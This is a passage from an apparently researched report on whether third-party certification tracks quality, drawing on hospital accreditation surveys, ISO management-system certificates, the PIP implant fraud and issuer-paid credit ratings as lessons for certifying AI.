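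The rule also requires accreditors to include the wording of Medicare's conditions in their own standards as a minimum, and to give CMS a crosswalk, or compliance mapping, that sets the exact text of each condition beside that of the matching standard. A reader can then see whether the standards omit anything. But a crosswalk covers only what the standards require, and the look-back surveys suggest that the bigger problem was inspectors failing to notice violations.

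An accreditor that performs below a threshold set by CMS will have to submit a plan of correction within 10 business days, and CMS will publish the plan once it approves it. CMS previously handled such problems through conversations and letters. One commenter warned that publication could expose accreditors to lawsuits and affect which accreditor hospitals choose. Publication should give hospitals and patients some idea of which accreditors are doing badly, though a hospital that wants an easy inspection could use the plans to find a lenient accreditor.

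### Watching inspectors instead of repeating their work

The rule replaces look-back surveys with direct observation. Observers working for CMS or a state will watch an accreditor's team inspect a hospital. They will then calculate a *process disparity rate*, the percentage of Medicare conditions that the team should have examined but did not. If it should have examined 100 and examined 75, the rate is 25%.

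In a pilot from June 2018 to July 2019, the average process disparity rate for 11 hospital inspections was 10%. An inspector could examine every condition, miss every deficiency and still score 0%, the best possible rate, so this figure can't be compared with the 42% from the look-back surveys. CMS data for fiscal year 2018 offer some evidence that thorough inspections can still produce inaccurate findings. Accreditors did well on process but poorly on results for emergency services, medical staff, radiology and several other subjects.

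A look-back survey can show that an accreditor missed a problem, but someone observing the accreditor's team can often see why, and can raise problems with the team's methods on the spot. In the pilot, some teams kept to a strict timetable even when they found something that needed further investigation. Some used yes/no checklists where a state team would have investigated further, and some may have accepted a hospital's word without checking records or watching staff at work. Years earlier, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Quality* had similarly reported that Joint Commission inspectors moved quickly between back-to-back sessions, with little time to follow up leads.

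Observation also spares hospitals a second full inspection within 60 days, and it prevents disputes over whether a hospital changed between inspections.

But observation can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. During the pilot, CMS told accreditors in advance which inspections it would watch. It worried that they would send their best teams, but was reassured when the same inspectors rarely reappeared. But even an average inspector may be more careful while being observed, just as hospital staff seem to be when inspectors visit. GAO made this criticism in 2004, when the Joint Commission tested a new inspection process by sending observers along with its inspectors. CMS now says that observation should come as a surprise to the accreditor as well, but that scheduling problems may force it to be flexible. Even without advance notice, inspectors will know they are being observed once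 the inspection starts.

In 2024, CMS proposed using both methods. Most commenters on this part of the proposal urged it to phase out or abandon look-back surveys, and CMS agreed. Their reasons were respectable, and the decision doesn't prove capture, but accreditors will no longer face the test that produced their worst results. State agencies can still investigate complaints at accredited hospitals, and will sometimes find serious deficiencies that an accreditor missed. But hospitals that attract complaints are not a representative sample, so those investigations can't show how often accreditors miss serious deficiencies.

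## Do ISO certificates track quality and safety?

Auditors who certify a company's management system check how the company goes about meeting targets that it mostly sets itself, so their work is further removed from outcomes than that of hospital accreditors. ISO/IEC 42001 applies this approach to AI but is too new to have much of a record. Three older standards have longer records: ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for the environment, and OHSAS 18001 for workplace safety, which ISO 45001 replaced in 2018.

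### What the auditor checks

An ISO 9001 auditor checks that a company has worked out what its customers and the law require, controls its production accordingly, and corrects the causes of faults. ISO 14001 requires environmental objectives, training, assigned responsibilities and internal audits. OHSAS 18001 requires similar arrangements for finding and controlling workplace hazards. None of them sets a maximum defect rate, emission level or injury rate. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) states that management standards of this kind "do not constrain the quality or nature of business outputs".

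A certified company can therefore make a bad product in two ways. First, it can follow sound procedures but approve a bad design. If a kettle manufacturer approves a handle that gets hot enough to burn, a good management system will ensure that every kettle matches that design. The complaints procedure should eventually lead to a new design, but only after enough customers have burned themselves. Second, the company can have a sound design and sound procedures but ignore them between audits.

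There is still reason to expect some benefit from certification. King and colleagues give the example of Ford, which could not observe whether its supplier Bridgestone-Firestone was maintaining the process controls that kept its tyres from failing. Quality practices broke down at one plant during a strike, and the faulty tyres caused both companies severe losses. A certificate that reliably showed whether those controls were working would have been valuable to Ford, even without information about individual tyres.

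### Workplace injuries

The most encouraging evidence comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Workplaces that later sought OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is selection in the sense used in the first section.

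The researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury numbers changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties by 24%.

A buyer benefits from both selection and improvement. Suppose that comparable workplaces have 5 cases per 100 workers a year, and that those about to seek certification have 4.5. If certification cuts their cases by 20%, they end up with 3.6. Certified workplaces then have 28% fewer cases than comparable uncertified ones, and a buyer can rely on that whole difference when choosing a supplier. But a government that required every workplace to get certified could hope for only the 20% reduction, and perhaps less, since unwilling workplaces might put less effort into it.

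The main doubt is that a company may seek certification because it has just decided to take safety seriously, perhaps after appointing a new manager, in which case injuries would have fallen anyway. Matching workplaces on their past records can't rule this out. Employers also report the injuries themselves, and certification could change how carefully they record them. If it makes them more careful, the true improvement is larger than 20%.

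The research centred on roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, although it drew on much larger databases. LRQA's *The Future in Focus* reports that ten certifiers supplied just over 1,300 certifications, to be matched against data on more than two million workplaces. BSI, which sells certification, as LRQA does, also told readers that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. That claim is too strong for a study of companies that chose to be certified.

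*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) followed 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and also found that their safety improved by more than expected after certification, as did their sales growth, productivity and profitability. The gains were larger in companies with more complex and tightly linked operations, where one mistake can spread quickly. That is plausible, because such companies have more use for formal procedures. But since almost everything improved at once, it may also be that companies get certified when they are doing well.

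The evidence on ISO 9001 is weaker here. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were far more likely to stay in business than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Even a slight improvement is interesting, because ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard. However, the study measured outcomes for employees and employers, not whether the companies' products got better. A certified company may survive for reasons other than the quality of its products, for example because customers insist on the certificate.

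### Two answers on ISO 14001

Two teams studied American industrial plants over roughly the same years and reached different conclusions about ISO 14001.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) estimates that ISO 14001 certification reduced the time plants spent out of compliance with clean air rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Of the 3,709 plants in the sample, 151 had joined ISO 14001 by the end of 2001. Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 for which regulators listed each plant as out of compliance, and controlled for its record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard existed.

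A simple comparison shows very little of this. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. (The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which can't be right if 96% of the plants averaged 12.5%.) The larger estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for which plants seek certification. Plants with middling records were the most likely to seek it, and the model in effect assumes that they would have done much worse without it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 52 days.

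Another problem with the outcome is that regulators decide whether a plant is out of compliance, and the nine whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of ISO 14001. One called it the "gold standard" of its kind, though he added that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass. If some regulators were a little more patient with certified plants, the data would show better compliance even if the plants had not changed.

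King and colleagues calculated how much toxic waste each of 7,899 manufacturing plants generated compared with what its size and industry would predict. This measure did not depend on regulators' judgement. Certified plants performed worse than their peers. The certificate therefore failed the selection test, although several members of the committee behind the standard had told Congress that it would identify companies with superior environmental performance.

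But the certificate did carry some information, because certified plants were more likely to have a working environmental management system. King and colleagues inferred this from changes the plants reported making after internal audits or employees' suggestions. Plants with such a system improved the following year. The researchers found no significant improvement from certification itself, though they caution that most plants had held their certificates only briefly.

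So a buyer could learn from an ISO 14001 certificate that a supplier was probably trying to reduce its waste, but not that it was cleaner than its competitors. Like the TRUSTe privacy seal, the certificate attracted worse applicants than average, but some ISO 14001 applicants seem to have wanted to show distant customers that they were making an effort. King and colleagues see it as a paradox that the more useful a standard's practices are to weak performers, the more of them will adopt it, and the less the certificate will distinguish the strong ones.

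The teams may disagree about improvement partly because they measured different things. Clean air rules mostly specify equipment, reporting and record-keeping, not how much a plant may emit. A management system that schedules inspections and makes somebody responsible for each permit is well suited to helping a plant comply with such rules. Reducing waste often takes new machinery or a different process, and ISO 14001 requires neither.

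That can't be the whole explanation, because *Covenants with weak swords*, another paper by Potoski and Prakash, found that among over 3,000 plants, certified ones also reduced their emissions more than others. King and colleagues regard this as consistent with their own results, because Potoski and Prakash did not separate having a management system from having a certificate for it. The distinction matters little to a buyer who can see only the certificate, but a great deal to a government deciding whether to require certificates, since a plant that already has a good system may gain nothing from paying someone to confirm it. Potoski and Prakash cite figures of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant for setting up a system and having it audited.

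### Certified companies that do not follow the standard

Some certified companies do little more than keep the paperwork. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared ISO 14001 plants by how well they had implemented the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, plants that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems had environmental results that were not statistically different from those of uncertified plants. Plants that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones. When the researchers pooled all the certified plants, they found no advantage over uncertified ones.

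Both groups held the same certificate, so an average across certified plants can hide a real benefit in some of them, and a buyer cannot tell which kind of plant it is dealing with. The auditors probably had some idea, but as with hospital accreditation, a simple pass does not include that information.

The wider literature is more positive about ISO 14001, but much of it relies on companies' assessments of themselves. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 studies selected from 2,796 candidates. Of the 94, 81% measured environmental impact through people's opinions, and only 14% used databases such as the US government's inventory of toxic releases. About three-quarters of the studies that identified their respondents had asked environmental managers, who are often responsible for the certificate. Only 17% of all the studies addressed the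 possibility that respondents were giving a flattering picture.

| Outcome | Studies | Share finding a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 100% |
| Rigour and effectiveness of environmental practices | 20 | 95% |
| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 92% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 71% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

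The benefits look most certain for compliance and management practices, which the standard addresses directly, and least certain for air and water pollution, though six studies of water are too few to say much. The standard may improve how companies manage the environment more reliably than it improves the environment itself. Or managers may find it easier to be optimistic about their own practices than about the level of a chemical in a river. The review can't separate the two explanations.

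The studies also underrepresent countries where many of the certificates are held. China and Japan hold about 43% of the certificates but appear in only 19% of the studies, while the United States, Spain and Canada account for nearly half of the studies but less than 8% of the certificates. Boiral and colleagues note that earlier research on China described some certifiers there as unscrupulous and profit-oriented. Results from the more heavily studied countries may not apply to certificates issued by such firms.

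### What changes an auditor's findings

All of these studies compare companies. In none of them did a second auditor visit certified sites to find out what the first had missed, so they test selection and improvement but not detection. Research on auditors comes closer to testing detection by examining why some report more problems than others.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, including pay, safety and child labour, at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when their team had less training or experience, when all its members were men, and when one of them had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

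These results can't show which auditors were right. An inexperienced team might miss problems, or an experienced one might record trivial ones. A factory that pays for its own audit may also differ from one whose customer pays, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fee. A later section describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that isolated it by changing the auditors' payment at random. Still, missed violations are a simpler explanation than a coincidence in which less training, familiarity with the client and payment by the client all went with better factories.

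Auditors can also miss problems when they have no conflict of interest. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel examined thousands of food-safety inspections by public health inspectors, who do not depend on fees from the businesses they inspect. The results still depended partly on the inspectors' schedules. Inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had been inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to keep them at work later than usual. They cited more after visiting a business with poor hygiene, perhaps because it had made them more alert.

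A certifier could fix some of this cheaply by limiting how many visits auditors make in a day or scheduling the riskiest site first. Changing auditors between visits should help too. Buyers can do less, because certificates rarely show how experienced the audit team was or whether it had audited the site before.

### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can carry out the prescribed audits for more than a decade and still miss a fraud in a product's main ingredient, as happened with the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law at the time required manufacturers of such implants to hire a *notified body*, a private certifier that a government has designated to assess medical devices. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland in 1997.

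TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also assessed the implants' design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. According to the facts set out by the Court of Justice of the European Union, between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times, announced every visit, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier.

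The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A scientific committee advising the European Commission later concluded that they ruptured more often than others, but found no convincing evidence that women should have intact ones removed as a precaution. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

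PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sought €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what the certifier's duties had been.

In February 2017, the European court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that EU law let each country set the conditions of any liability to patients. The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion.

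This standard is difficult for patients to use because a certifier that has not looked at invoices is unlikely to find suspicious ones, and so may never have a duty to look. But if certifiers had to pay for every fraud that a determined client could hide, few would take on the work, and those that did would charge a great deal.

Other rulings were less favourable to TÜV Rheinland. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the German court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients if it neglects its duties. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held the certifier liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The certifier maintained throughout that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

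The EU changed the rules before most of these cases were over. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and test samples. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory but required only one every five years. During those audits, notified bodies also had to test samples of the devices or check the manufacturing process. A lead auditor could generally no longer audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

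One of the new requirements would have made PIP's fraud harder to hide. For devices in the highest risk class, the notified body must, where appropriate, check that the quantity of material a manufacturer has bought or produced matches the number of finished devices. A company that bought enough approved gel for 20,000 implants but sold 100,000 would have to explain the difference. The check still relies on paperwork, but this includes invoices from a supplier that has no reason to join the fraud. Manufacturers continued to choose and pay their notified bodies.

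### When the certificates carried information

OHSAS 18001 has the best record of the three standards, partly because injuries are easy to count. Employers log them and a government agency collects the numbers. The standard is also designed to find and remove hazards. ISO 14001 has a good record on regulatory compliance, which is close to what it requires, and a less consistent one on pollution. It is harder to tell whether companies with ISO 9001 certificates make better products, because nobody collects comparable figures on product defects across industries.

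Even the OHSAS 18001 result is an average. If certified workplaces have 20% fewer injuries as a group, some may have improved greatly and others not at all, as Aravind and Christmann found with ISO 14001. PIP, which also had a certified quality system, would hardly have affected the average for medical device manufacturers. A buyer worried about rare but serious failures needs evidence that auditors catch them, which average injury rates do not provide.

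If some audit teams regularly find more problems than others at similar companies, a certifier can have a strict team recheck a sample of the sites that a lenient team has passed. Certifiers already have records of which auditor visited which client and what they found, so they could start with those.

ISO/IEC 42001's position is closer to ISO 9001's than to OHSAS 18001's. It covers many kinds of harm, from biased hiring to wrong diagnoses, and no agency counts them by company. A researcher who wanted to repeat the injury study for AI could get certification dates from certifiers, as Viswanathan and colleagues did, but would have no comparable record of harms by company to match them with.

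## What did credit ratings paid for by issuers show?

Bond defaults are much easier to count than harms from AI. A borrower either makes a payment on time or misses it, and researchers can compare each default with the borrower's earlier rating. The two largest rating agencies also switched from charging investors to charging the companies whose bonds they rate, so researchers can check whether the ratings changed.

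### What a rating claims

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D (default). Most grades have three steps, called *notches*, such as A+, A and A−. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are *investment grade*, and the rest are speculative, or junk. A BBB rating implies that BBB bonds as a group will default more often than A bonds and less often than BB bonds, which anyone with enough records can check.

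John Moody introduced the first ratings in 1909 and sold them to readers in a printed volume. No rule required anyone to use them, but Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt found in *The Value of Ratings* (2024) that they moved bond yields. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. One explanation, given in Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), is that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying. By 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

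Regulation made ratings nearly compulsory. American bank regulators wrote ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognised rating agencies. Many pension funds and money market funds may buy only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. A company can still sell an unrated bond, but it loses many potential buyers. These rules also make a high rating useful to some investors even if they don't believe it.

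### What happened when S&P changed its payer

For four years, Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors, while both rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Until S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's rated the same bond higher than S&P did. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared.

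S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. Moody's had rated the same bonds, so a recession or new regulation that affected both agencies can't explain the change. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

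S&P may have been too harsh before the switch, so its higher ratings afterward were not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. It interprets the higher ratings as better informed. This is plausible because, as Becker and Milbourn note, agencies consider a company's non-public information only if the company pays them. The switch may have given S&P both better information about its largest clients and a reason to inflate their ratings. An AI certifier that sees a vendor's internal test results only because the vendor hired it is in much the same position.

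### Competition from Fitch

Fitch, a third agency, had a small share of corporate bond ratings until the late 1990s. It issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether S&P and Moody's behaved differently where Fitch competed harder.

Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose with Fitch's market share. A typical increase in that share raised ratings by 0.19 notches, equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a notch. As Fitch's share grew, the ratings also tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was high.

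Defaults do not appear to have been harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Ordinary accounting ratios predicted them just as well there as elsewhere, so the information was available. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question using a different method to account for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence from New York's garages, where competition raised pass rates mainly for the customers most likely to leave.

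### An agency paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small agency, was a different kind of competitor because it charged investors. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) studied what happened to S&P's ratings of a company after Egan-Jones began rating it too. The sample covered 588 companies from 1999 to 2011.

Xia calculated each company's chance of default with a standard financial model and measured how closely S&P's ratings followed it. According to the CFA Institute's summary of the paper (2014), the ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones began covering the company. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades. S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones gave the lower rating, which suggests that it feared looking lax and was not simply copying its rival.

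This is one of the more hopeful findings about the issuer-pays model. Issuers still paid S&P, but S&P now had a competitor, Egan-Jones, that didn't need their business and could embarrass S&P. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so some of the improvement may have another cause, although Xia used several methods to address this.

Investor-paid ratings aren't necessarily better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors can have conflicts of interest too, because someone who already owns a bond would like it to have a high rating. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely declaring that it didn't know whether its subscribers were betting for or against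 particular securities, according to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors subject to capital rules would welcome this, because a generous rating lets them earn more without holding more capital.

### How CDOs got their AAA ratings

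The worst failure was in *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), which pool many debts and sell slices of the income, called tranches. Suppose a CDO holds $100 million of loans and its safest tranche is worth $70 million. The other tranches absorb the first $30 million of losses, so an agency might rate the safest one AAA. If the agency lets the AAA tranche grow to $82 million, the others can absorb only $18 million. A $20 million loss would then reach the AAA investors, who thought their debt was among the safest in the world.

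Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one major agency's own data on 916 CDOs. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would rate AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. In a 2009 draft, they report that 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward. On average, the agency added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA tranche.

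CDOs that did badly in the model received the largest upward adjustments. In the lowest fifth, an average of 42.6% of the CDO qualified for AAA under the model, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the average was 85.3%, with essentially no adjustment. Strengths that the model left out, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had worse downgrades later, which is the opposite of what good judgement should have produced.

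The agency also departed from its standards for default risk. Of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met its reported AAA standard, and more than 90% met only its AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its standards.

None of this proves that anyone deliberately sold a false rating. Griffin and Tang note that SEC staff examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But the underwriters had plenty of influence. They could run the agencies' software themselves before asking for a rating, and if they couldn't agree with an agency, they could end the contract for a small fee and go to another one.

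Requiring two ratings, so that an issuer can't hide the worse one, may not make ratings more reliable. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other adjusted its own result upward. If certifiers loosen their standards to match each other like this, a second certificate adds little.

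### The case that the models were to blame

Honest agencies would also have rated many CDOs too highly, because their models underestimated how often loans default together. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a tranche loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. If the loans always default together, because the same fall in house prices causes both defaults, the chance is 10%. A small mistake about correlation can make a risky tranche look very safe, and the agencies had little experience of nationwide falls in house prices that could have helped them correct such mistakes.

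Some errors were more basic. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) is a case study of faulty rating models for another complex product. Moody's and S&P both had computer errors in rating these products, according to press reports that Griffin and Tang cite.

But a faulty model doesn't explain why an agency would override it in the client's favour. It also doesn't easily explain why, in a study summarised by the Review of Finance, the agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever class of assets earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured products such as CDOs as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds. New products can be both lucrative and hard to model, so honest error could have produced this pattern, but a conflict of interest fits it better.

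Charging issuers can't be the whole explanation either, because the same agencies also charged issuers for corporate bond ratings, which performed much better. Even where competition from Fitch was strongest, speculative-grade companies defaulted more than twice as often as investment-grade ones. Average corporate ratings fell slightly between 1995 and 2006, although issuers paid for them throughout.

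The corporate bond and CDO markets differed in ways that matter for AI. Many companies issue bonds, and they have long records and publish accounts that outsiders can use to check a rating. A few investment banks put together many of the CDOs. These banks brought the rating agencies repeat business and could redesign a CDO until it just reached the rating they wanted.

### Repairs after the crisis

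Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which made it easier to sue rating agencies and told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate afterward. Ratings fell, agencies gave more false warnings, and downgrades carried less information.

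After the law, agencies gave bonds speculative grades 20% more often and issued nearly twice as many false warnings, according to Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015). Bond and share prices fell about half as much as before when an agency announced a downgrade.

A certifier can become stricter without becoming more accurate. Certifier A from the first section passed 72 of 80 safe products and 4 of 20 unsafe ones. Suppose that fear of lawsuits makes it pass only 56 of the safe products and 3 of the unsafe ones. About 5% of the products it passes are still unsafe. But only 17 of the 41 products it refuses (41%) are unsafe, down from 16 of 24 (67%). Buyers would take its refusals less seriously, as investors seem to have done with downgrades.

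The comparison covers 2006 to 2012, so it includes the financial crisis as well as the new law. After their public humiliation, the agencies might have become more cautious even without the law. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more liability makes a certifier more accurate. A certifier usually faces much more liability for passing a bad product than for refusing a good one, so its easiest response is to refuse more often.

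In May 2010 the Senate approved a more ambitious plan, an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board supervised by the SEC would have assigned an agency to rate each new structured product. The issuer would still have paid the agency but would no longer have chosen it. Congress replaced the board with a study in the final law, and the SEC never created the board. Assigning agencies to issuers therefore remains untested in credit ratings, though a later section describes evidence from another industry.

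A 2013 European Union law generally requires issuers of re-securitisations, which are structured products built from other structured products, to rotate agencies every four years. The European Commission had proposed rotation for a much wider range of ratings. Re-securitisations had become rare after the crisis, so the rule provides little evidence on whether rotation works. The same law requires issuers who want a structured product rated to hire two agencies, an arrangement that had not protected buyers of AAA CDOs.

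### Private ratings for insurers

American insurance regulation still relies on credit ratings, and it now provides a new test of them. Insurers increasingly buy *private credit*, which is lending outside the public bond market. Much of it carries a *private-letter rating*, which the agency discloses only to the issuer and a limited group of investors. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are state regulators, usually converts a recognised agency's rating directly into the grade that determines how much capital an insurer must hold.

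Private-letter ratings made up 42% of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25% in 2023, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use. The three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from roughly 2,000 to about 7,000, according to IMF figures quoted by Institutional Investor.

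In these transactions, a generous rating can benefit both the issuer, which borrows more cheaply, and the insurer, which earns a higher yield without having to hold more capital. Any loss would fall on policyholders who have never heard of the rating. Having the insurer pay for the rating instead of the issuer wouldn't remove the incentive to inflate it.

Assessments by the NAIC's own analysts provide a rough check on the agencies' ratings. In 2023, 109 securities that the analysts had assessed moved to private-letter ratings. The agencies rated nearly all of them higher than the analysts had, by an average of 2.74 notches, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The difference averaged 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones. In 17 cases, the higher rating moved a bond from speculative to investment grade.

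Fitch publicised the findings in a report on its smaller rivals. KBRA, one of those rivals, replied that the NAIC had withdrawn its report and that 109 securities were a small part of the 8,152 privately rated ones that insurers held. The sample would also show a larger gap than a random one, because insurers had most to gain from a private rating when the NAIC's analysts had been strict. The gap of 2.74 notches is therefore a poor estimate of average rating inflation, but it may be a fair measure of what an insurer could gain by shopping for a second opinion.

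A larger study, *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026) by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, reached a similar estimate by counting losses. It found that insurers were about twice as likely to record a credit loss on a privately rated bond as on a public one with the same grade. According to The Royal Gazette, the study estimated that private ratings were inflated by two to three notches, so a private BBB is about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. The loss rates were below 1%, but those were fairly good economic years.

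Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), replying on behalf of KBRA, object that the study counts accounting losses, not defaults, and treats a loss of one dollar like a loss of millions. They also point out that the strongest results come from speculative-grade bonds, which are only about 10% of the privately rated total, and that the data don't show which agency issued each rating. They add that even if the study is right, insurers would need only about $4 billion more capital, roughly 0.5% of the industry's current capital.

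These objections are reasonable against a claim that private ratings endanger the whole industry, but less convincing as a defence of the ratings. A small average shortfall can hide a large one at an insurer that relies heavily on private ratings. Issuers and insurers also pay KBRA for this work. Default records broken down by agency and private grade would settle much of the dispute.

Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, estimate that privately rated bonds carry extra risk equivalent to about three rating notches. They attribute a substantial part of this to the difficulty of selling such bonds, which a credit rating isn't supposed to measure, so the ratings may be less inflated than they appear. But they also found that the life insurers most affected by a proposed increase in capital charges greatly increased their use of private ratings after the proposal, and safer lending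 would not explain that timing.

The NAIC voted in August 2024 to let its analysts challenge ratings, but it delayed the start, which was planned for January 2026, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the procedure for the NAIC. An analyst flags a doubtful rating, insurers have 45 days to supply information, and the analysts make their own assessment. They can ask for the rating's removal only if it differs from theirs by at least three notches, and a group of regulators then votes. The average gap in the NAIC's 2023 sample was below that threshold.

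Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use this power rarely. They acknowledge that the NAIC has no criteria of its own for rating agencies beyond SEC registration, so regulators rely on the agencies "with no oversight". They write that the NAIC is developing a way to assess each agency. In September 2026 the NAIC set out further checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, as Rodriguez reported in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (2026). A month later, life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities, according to St. Clair's *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (2026).

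### How far the comparison with AI goes

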